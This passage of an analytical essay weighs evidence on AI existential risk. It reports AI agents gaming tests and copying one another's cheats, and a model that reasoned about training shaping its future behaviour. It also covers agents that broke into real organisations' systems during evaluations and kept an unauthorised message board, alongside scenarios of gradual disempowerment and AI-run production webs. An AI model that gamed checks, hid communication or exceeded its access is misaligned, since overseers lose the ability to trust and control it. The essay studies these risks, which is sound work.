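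OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news item *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

These numbers are evidence both for and against premise 3. At the bottom of the table, models on the market fail to do what their users meant about half the time or more. At the top, developers have made the problem rare, which suggests that effort can reduce it. A sceptic about existential risk can reasonably point to the 0.8%. The main reason for caution is that Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks in artificial settings, and we can't tell from a low rate there what a model would do if the stakes were high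 and cheating were hard to detect. Deleting a colleague's file is also not an attempt to gain power, though the two may be linked. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in their own tests of what models can do, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that it turned up in every one. In the institute's cybersecurity exercises, all five models it examined took shortcuts or did things the rules forbade, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI points out that a model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks, so cheating can spoil the tests people use to judge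 how dangerous a model is.

Carlsmith's later premises depend on how misbehaviour adds up across many systems. The most relevant evidence comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

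Labelling the cheat as rejected did not help much, since most agents copied it anyway. The habit also carried over when Vaid gave agents a fresh problem with nothing in the record. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier task, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

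This gives some support to the idea behind premises 4 and 5 that many small failures need not be independent. If they were, agents that rarely cheat alone would also rarely cheat in teams, but Vaid found that they cheat most of the time after seeing it done. However, the agents were copying a way to pass a test. The results don't show that they would copy an attempt to take control of something, or that the people running a real company would fail to notice. The instruction that passing work is accepted may also have come close to permission, at least for the 33%.

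### A model that reasons about its own training

Instrumental convergence implies that a system with a goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes something similar in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Two researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, were reading transcripts from routine tests when they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later models. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common. The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

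In this case, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning would work equally well for a bad goal. A misaligned model could behave well throughout training so that training left its goals alone, then act on them after release. That would make premise 3 much more likely, since developers would have trouble telling a safe model from one that was waiting to be released. The 2023 review had listed a similar ability, knowing what they are and whether they are in training or in use, among the preconditions for AI systems to seek power dangerously.

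The observation comes from transcripts of one model, in which the reasoning appeared only occasionally, and it does not show that GLM-5.3 has any stable goal to protect. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out what would earn a reward in training. If so, it may be closer to guessing what an examiner wants than to scheming.

### The incidents disclosed in July

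Cheating in a sealed test harms nobody outside it, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had gone outside their tests and accessed other organisations' computers.

OpenAI's case was the break-in at Hugging Face that helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of AI. The agents ran on several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" one that OpenAI was still testing. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks that offered no safe way to give up. It also describes an unauthorised message board among the agents, which came back after it was wiped.

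This is the nearest thing so far to instrumental convergence outside a thought experiment. The agents broke into another company as a means to a harmless goal, a good result on a test. Anyone who held in 2023 that AI systems had never done this would have to revise that view. But the agents sought only answers to a test, which is far from accumulating power in general, and Thorstad's question about how far such behaviour would go remains open.

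The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In more than 141,000 test runs, it found three in which Claude models had hacked into real organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice target. Anthropic had told them that the setting was simulated and had no internet access, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet available. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

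Three in 141,000 is not a useful estimate of how often models misbehave, because most runs may have offered no way to reach a real system. How the three models responded to signs that their targets were real is more informative. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but then reasoned that it was not. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

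Only Opus 4.7's case is clear evidence of misalignment, because a model that attacks a target while believing it is in an exercise is doing as it was told. The newest model's restraint is mildly encouraging about premise 3, but this is only one incident. The incidents fall short of premise 4 on almost every count. They happened in tests rather than ordinary use, some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails, and the known damage was far below a trillion dollars. The incidents do show how such a chain might start. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity company, told the Associated Press that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should not be surprised when it meets the goal in ways they never intended.

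Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". In every case the model first stated, correctly this time, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation might be harmless in practice if it is never wrong about that, but Mythos 5 had mistaken a real environment for a simulated one.

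## How could people lose control gradually?

In the cheating tests and the July break-ins, AI systems did things their developers did not want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if that never happened again. In its scenario, no machine has to seek power or deceive anyone. Companies, governments and ordinary people replace human work and judgement with AI because it is cheaper or better, and after enough replacements nobody has much reason to take people's wishes into account. A version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

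The argument has six claims:

1. The economy, the state and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
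4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

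The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. An employer who needs staff has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that needs taxpayers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Implicit alignment is this pressure to serve people, which institutions face because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. It affects even employers and ministers who don't care about the people concerned. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

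*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects to the first claim because the paper asserts that social systems are "fairly aligned" without showing it. The essay cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose.

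In reply, *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to the growth in population, wealth and life expectancy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires only the modest claim that people have something to lose. The Gilens and Page result may even support their argument. If ordinary Americans have so little say over policy, something other than their votes must explain why they live as well as they do, and their usefulness is a plausible explanation.

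### The economy: richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate the economy. People in rich countries can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas all have their own reasons to help supply it. Customers can pay because they also do work that somebody wants. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP when it is divided by who buys rather than who earns. Together, these figures reflect an economy in which people mostly make things for other people.

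Earlier machines left this arrangement intact because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines could not do. Using a calculator, for example, still required someone who knew what to calculate. AI might be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones, leaving displaced workers without other work to take up.

The argument therefore depends on AI outcompeting people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that the gradual scenarios share. Some human work might survive because customers prefer a person, as they may with nurses, priests or musicians. People's leverage would depend on which work survived as well as how much. A government has to negotiate when power station workers strike, but it could ignore a strike by massage therapists for years, however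 well they were paid.

Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons why firms would hand work over to AI quickly. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a competitor that does not. A company can copy an AI system as fast as it can buy computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software.

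The last reason is that when people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage makes AI necessary sooner. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Demand for radiologists grew in the following years. If medical schools had taken his advice, hospitals would have had little choice but to rely on whatever software existed, even if he was wrong about the technology.

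An invented example illustrates how people's influence could change as labour's share of income shrinks. Suppose an economy has a total income of $100. Workers earn $60 of it and need $30 for food, housing and energy. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while labour's share falls from 60% to 9%.

| | Total income | Labour's share | Total wages | Cost of necessities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
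| Today | $100 | 60% | $60 | $30 |
| Larger economy, same prices | $1,000 | 9% | $90 | $30 |
| Larger economy, necessities four times dearer | $1,000 | 9% | $90 | $120 |

In the second row, workers are better off than they are today, because their wages have risen by half and nothing they need has become more expensive. But they now earn 9 cents of every dollar, down from 60. A firm that ignored them used to miss a large part of its market, but now it could do very well by competing for the other 91 cents. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep or even add to their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. Rapid growth may hide the change.

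In the third row, wages are the same, but data centres and automated factories have bid up the price of land and energy. Workers are $30 short of what they need, even though the economy is ten times as rich as before. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. It could also happen without competition for land and energy, if companies stopped maintaining the supply chains people rely on because serving machines had become more profitable.

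The example leaves out income from property. If everyone owned a fair share of the machines, people could lose their wages and still direct most of the economy's spending. But the richest tenth of American households now own close to nine tenths of the stock that households hold, so most workers could not live on dividends. Someone, most obviously the state, would have to redistribute either the ownership or the income.

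Absolute disempowerment is much less certain than relative disempowerment. If people spend roughly a tenth of the world's income on food today, an economy ten times as large could feed them for about 1% of its income at today's prices. People would go hungry in such an economy only if prices rose enormously or whoever controlled the rest of the income refused to give up that 1%. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that people could only hope for generosity, because they would have no way to demand it.

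They count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what resources are used for. The loss might not be permanent, since the workers in the second row could still vote for a different arrangement if they wanted one and the state carried it out.

### Culture: ideas that no longer need people

What they would want depends partly on culture, the beliefs, stories, habits and tastes that people pick up from one another. Culture evolves as some ideas spread and others die out, and the ones that spread best need not be true or good for anyone. But until now every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on, so an idea that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

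The limit has never been strict. Harmful ideas die out only if they destroy the people who hold them faster than they spread to others, and many miserable customs have survived. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and it lasted because the victims could still work, marry and raise daughters.

AI could weaken even this limit. In the milder case, AI produces most of what people read, watch and listen to. 80,000 Hours describes media companies using it to make increasingly addictive content, until entertainment becomes a means of persuasion and starts to shape politics. The audience is still human, so an idea that destroyed its audience would disappear with it, although it could do a great deal of damage first.

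The limit disappears once AI systems read one another's output, learn from it and act on it, because an idea can then circulate without any human host. It could keep spreading even if it left people idle, childless or dead. Cheating spread this way, on a very small scale, among the agents in Vaid's experiments.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls it a great point that cultural evolution has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would end once AI made human labour obsolete. However, he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or on a few people holding power.

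Still, harmful ideas would not necessarily win. People might notice that some AI-made culture was bad for them and pay for something else, or ban it. That would work only while they had the money or a government willing to ban it, so the argument about culture depends heavily on the other two.

### The state: taxpayers it can do without

Rulers have often listened to their subjects because they needed money from them. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he needed taxes for a war against the Scots, and its members used the occasion to press their grievances. Modern governments need many people to pay income tax. They also need officials to carry out decisions and soldiers and police to enforce them. Any of these people can refuse, unless automated armies and police have taken their place.

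If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue by taxing the profits of a few AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would then have little incentive to represent its citizens. Elections might continue, but between them citizens could no longer withhold work or taxes to put pressure on a government that broke its promises.

The main historical comparison in *Gradual disempowerment* is the rentier state, which lives largely on income from abroad, usually from oil, and has little need to tax its own people. The paper's argument relies heavily on this comparison, and one reader on the web forum LessWrong wanted more historical evidence than it provides. Political scientists have, however, studied rentier states for about fifty years.

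### What oil has done to democracy

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay about Iran. He observed that a government with enough oil money can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it free to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, surveys the work of later scholars, who condensed the idea into "no representation without taxation".

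The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, both rentier states, have spent a good deal of their oil money on their citizens while allowing them very little political power. This looks much more like relative disempowerment than absolute. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use called a token tax, takes the comparison with rentier states too far when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which illustrate the theory better than the paper's description suggests.

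The firmest finding in Ross's 2013 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, is that oil helps dictatorships survive. At the time of the review, no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

For the comparison with AI, the reason matters as much as the result. If oil were harmful because of something peculiar to the Middle East, we would learn little from it about AI. If it is harmful because it frees governments from needing taxes, we might learn a good deal. Three pieces of evidence favour the second explanation:

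- According to Ross's work with Jørgen Juel Andersen, oil became a serious obstacle to democracy only in the late 1970s, after many developing countries had nationalised their oil industries and their governments began to receive most of the money.
- Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government income and found that changes in government revenue, rather than income from resources as such, drive the effect.
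- In a field experiment in the Blora district of Indonesia, which Ross describes, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more. A "windfall" treatment did not.

However, Ross calls the correlations across countries somewhat fragile and says there is no consensus on how oil has its effect. One rival explanation is that oil money makes office more valuable, so rulers work harder to stay in power. If that is right, the lesson for AI would be about as worrying, because control of a state with enormous AI revenue would be very valuable.

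Other researchers doubt that the effect exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own pasts from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Andersen and Ross replied that this method mixes the decades before nationalisation with those after it. When they used Haber and Menaldo's data but allowed the effect to differ after 1980, the result reversed. Prichard and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on poor revenue data.

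Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico were long-standing dictatorships that produced oil, and both became democracies at the end of the last century. They think oil may even have helped new democracies last in some places.

There is even less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Ross calls the findings ambiguous, partly because there are few oil-rich democracies to study. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark are all major producers and stable democracies, and that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Studies within democracies do find that windfalls help local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, when central government transfers to towns rose by 10%, the share of towns where auditors found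 corruption rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

This research supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Revenue that a government does not have to raise from its citizens probably helps whoever is in power stay there. By analogy, AI revenue would probably entrench today's dictatorships, but an established democracy might survive it fairly well.

The comparison may also understate the danger, because an oil state can do without its people's taxes but still needs their work. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped exports, and the shah left the country within weeks. If machines had run the oilfields, the strikers would not have had that power over him. Oil states show what happens when a government loses one reason to listen to its people but still has several others. No state has ever lost all of them, so we can't confirm or rule out the stronger claim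 from history.

### Why repairing one system strains another

The three arguments are stronger together than separately. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay written after the paper, Kulveit describes how people repeatedly responded to his concerns. When he says that people will lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state will have less reason to do so, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will make it. When he doubts the culture, they look for an economic or political solution. He calls this a shell game because the solution always lies in a system other than the one being discussed. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all of them fail if a falling need for people weakens every system at once.

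Replacing lost wages with state payments can make people more dependent on their political influence. Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job to AI and the state starts paying her a basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, equal to her old wage. She can buy as much as before. But her employer needed her work, and she could leave for another warehouse if he treated her badly. The state needs nothing from her in exchange for the payment, she cannot get it anywhere else, and a new law could halve it. She still has a vote, but she depends on it far more than she used to because her wages and her freedom to resign no longer protect her.

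Meanwhile the state has become more dependent on the companies it taxes. If three AI companies pay most of the budget, ministers will be reluctant to offend any of them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and the media to win friendlier rules, which help them grow further. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar feedback loops across all three systems, with economic power shaping culture and politics, and cultural change altering how people vote and what they buy.

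It is less clear why the feedback loops should weaken human control. Systems that influence one another can also correct one another, and democratic governments have broken up monopolies and banned child labour against the wishes of powerful firms. The best reply is that the voters in those cases were also indispensable as workers and taxpayers. This may well be right, but it assumes that their economic usefulness, and not just their votes, forced the change.

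### Would people not notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to resist a gradual loss of control, because the pressures on each system spill over into the others, including the institutions people would use to resist. AI might also give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to organise.

80,000 Hours describes a plausible scenario in which the first people to hand decisions to AI do well. A trading firm's AI beats its human rivals, and politicians with AI advisers win elections, so competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price falls. Officials find that they do not understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. There is never an obvious moment to rebel, and the people who might have changed course no longer know how by the time the results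 are plainly bad.

The shift could also begin well before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which could win by being more efficient even if their output reflected human values less faithfully.

People can notice a problem without solving it. Most governments have known about climate change since at least the early 1990s, and global emissions were far higher thirty years later. But three parts of the paper's answer rest more on assertion than on evidence.

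"Gradual Disempowerment" says that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is plausible for two firms selling the same product, though a law binding both would remove most of the pressure. It is less plausible for countries. North Korea has been much poorer than South Korea for half a century and still exists. A country that fell behind in military AI might be in more danger, but from war rather than ordinary economic competition.

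They also expect companies to use their wealth to turn politics and culture in favour of replacing people. Companies will surely try, but rich industries have often lost such fights, as tobacco companies did over advertising and smoking in public places. The paper does not estimate how much richer the AI industry would have to be to be certain of winning.

The third assertion is that the loss of control would be permanent, which it must be to count as "existential". Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" and describe forces that would make recovery difficult. Whether those forces could prevent recovery for good depends on their size and speed, and the paper estimates neither. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

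Some researchers hope to leave the problem until we have superhuman AI that is aligned with us, which could then work out how to keep people in charge. Kulveit asks who "us" would be. The developer is likely to be a powerful company or government, and weaker AI may already have changed what that institution wants by the time it builds the stronger one. He accepts that better intelligence might solve the problem, and that gradual disempowerment matters most if a sudden loss of control does not happen first. He also thinks the gradual process makes coups more likely. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author agrees that the paper does not say enough about how gradual disempowerment relates to a takeover.

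### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, which 80,000 Hours summarises as follows:

- **Measuring and monitoring.** Researchers would track how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, and agree on warning signs in advance.
- **Preventing excessive AI influence.** Governments could require human oversight of certain decisions and tax AI revenue progressively, while societies develop norms that favour human judgement.
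- **Strengthening human control.** This includes more robust democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.
- **System-wide alignment.** Researchers would study how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values, which the authors call "ecosystem alignment".

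The remedies differ greatly in how ready they are. Statisticians could start on the first now, although measurements help only if someone acts on them. The fourth is still mostly a research field in its infancy rather than a policy anyone could adopt.

Taxing AI is among the most concrete proposals. *Position* proposes that governments pass a token tax early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Such a law is easier to win while the public still has bargaining power. But a government that lives on a token tax gets its money from AI instead of from its people, which puts it in the position of a rentier state. The tax would replace the lost revenue but would not make the government depend on its citizens again.

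A better design might give people a claim that a later government would find hard to withdraw. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses Norway's oil fund as an example of how a capable state can turn concentrated profits into a lasting public asset. It also warns that AI profits differ from oil profits, and AI profits can probably move abroad much more easily than an oilfield can. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, so the fund may show what good institutions can do with a windfall rather than how to create such institutions.

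Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and they do not claim that the four kinds of remedy together would stop it. They also write that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

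## How could institutions fail people when each AI does its job?

An AI system can do what its operator wants and still serve the public badly. The operator may have chosen a poor measure of success, or many systems that each serve their own operator may together produce something none of the operators wanted. Human organisations already have both problems. In the years before 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo gave its branch staff high quotas for selling accounts because it assumed that customers with many accounts were loyal. Staff met the quotas partly by opening perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for, which made customers look more loyal than they were.

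### Getting what we can measure

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes what happens when AI makes organisations far better at meeting measurable targets. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't teach an AI to advise Bob on whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no result soon afterwards shows whether the advice was good. AI therefore makes it much easier to persuade Bob than to inform him.

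Christiano expects something similar in most institutions. Companies treat profit as a measure of what they do for consumers, but eventually they would make much of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Legislators would pass laws that appear to solve problems, while voters would lose the ability to see those problems. Investors would try to do some good with their growing wealth, but their advisers would mainly be good at making them feel they had.

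For a while, people can repair the measures. Suppose a bank responds to a scandal by tracking complaints as well as sales. Its sales software might then learn to pick customers who never read their statements. The bank adds random telephone checks, and the software learns to pick people who are too embarrassed to admit they don't remember opening an account. Eventually the staff can't keep up, so the bank buys a second AI system to design the checks, and that system also has to be given a score.

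Christiano admits that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that people really would be getting richer. His essay is a forecast without data. The Wells Fargo case supports his point about measures, but people did eventually catch the bank. AI could also make some neglected goals easier to measure, for instance by having a short conversation with every customer about whether their accounts suit them. Christiano's argument requires AI to weaken people's ability to notice such failures faster than it strengthens that ability.

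### An economy that stops needing customers

Christiano's companies still have to sell things to people. Those in Andrew Critch's "production web" eventually do not. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story roughly as follows:

1. Several technology companies sell software that advises managers on more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including supervising staff.
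2. The software spreads through almost every industry, because companies that hold back lose business. One company develops a version that can do engineering and improve the management software itself.
3. Highly automated companies make deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Mines, builders, utilities and robotic factories form a loop that needs nothing from outside. Their workers retire on generous terms, and everyone enjoys very cheap goods.
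4. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains.
5. People finally agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

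Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or shutting down one company might likewise achieve little. He thinks it is necessary both to give AI systems better goals and to reduce the competitive pressure on everybody.

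The fifth stage is the hardest to believe. Looking after people might cost a rich automated economy very little, so companies that did it would be at only a small disadvantage. If most companies grew by 10% a year and one spent enough on human welfare to cut its growth to 9.9%, that company would take about 760 years to shrink to half its original size relative to the others. If waiting for human decisions cut its growth to 5%, the same decline would take about 15 years. Preserving clean air and farmland could reduce growth by more than 0.1 percentage points. Even so, competition seems to give companies a fairly weak reason to let people die and a much stronger reason to stop asking them what to do. The production web is therefore more convincing as a route to permanent disempowerment than to extinction.

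### Why two sensible firms both drop human review

The pressure in the second stage can arise even if no one is reckless. Suppose two rival firms each decide whether to have people review their AI systems' decisions. Review takes time, but it prevents mistakes that hurt the whole market. In the table, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
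|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A does better by dropping review in both cases, and so does B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it. An AI adviser perfectly aligned with its own firm would correctly recommend dropping review.

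Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that drops review. A firm that drops it alone gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets when both firms keep it. If the other firm has dropped review, a firm gets 2 − 2 = 0 by dropping it too, which is less than the 1 it gets by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep review, each gets 3, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. If the regulator catches only some offenders, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of being caught is above one half.

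This is the prisoner's dilemma, but real markets need not have its structure. A firm may lose money by dropping human review if its customers value the review or if lawsuits follow. Firms that deal with each other for years can also punish a rival that breaks an informal agreement. In Critch's variant with competing countries, however, the regulators face the same choice as the firms, and no higher authority can fine them. This leaves open whether well-aligned AI systems could negotiate a way out.

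### When no one in particular is responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the harms that AI could do to whole societies by who is responsible for them.

| Who created the AI, and what they expected | Type of risk |
|---|---|
| No single group is mainly accountable | Diffusion of responsibility |
| One group, which expected no major effect on society | Bigger than expected |
| One group, which expected a large effect but no serious danger | Worse than expected |
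| One group, which foresaw harm and accepted it for profit or influence | Wilful indifference |
| Criminals or other non-state groups that intended harm | Criminal weaponisation |
| A state that intended harm | State weaponisation |

The production web belongs in the first row, the only one with nobody to question, sue or arrest. The classification covers every case by construction and does not indicate how likely each one is, but it helps show where the usual remedies have no one to target.

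Critch and Russell also tell a more modest story about a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal. Police use it too, and investigate the unemployed more closely. The resulting arrests confirm the predictions. Courts struggle to ban the program because it uses only information that anyone can obtain. The employers, the police and the program's developers can all reasonably defend their actions.

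One real example is the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Responsibility may become harder to trace when AI agents create other agents to do parts of a job, or when models train one another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists such chains among the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does.

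### Testing AI agents in teams

Two experiments from late 2026 show responsibility getting lost among AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In the main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and catching 27 of them would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

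Teams chose to save money much more often than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which was to build a news recommender that weighed misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of a team on another task.

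Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it would harm patients and, when they did discover it, less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically explained 84% of it. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

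Most of the obvious remedies, such as having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. This raised the teams' scores by 32 points on average. This result is better evidence about the cause than the transcripts are, because the researchers changed who was responsible and saw the scores change.

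Those teams had a common employer, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person and had to share something scarce. In 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models, it compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other.

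| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share a queue before a software release (% of best feasible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients seek urgent appointments at a full clinic (% of cases handled successfully) | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

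In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member made a special request. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams. Agents in teams often overrode one another's changes, and in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about someone.

Some of the failures closely resemble those of large human organisations. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5's teams missed some cases when patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of those cases, some agent knew every relevant fact by the end, but none had made the booking in time.

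One remedy was to instruct the agents to offer urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded in 95% of cases, better than the single agent. But no one set of instructions worked everywhere, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents that happen to meet in a shared system may have no leader to instruct them.

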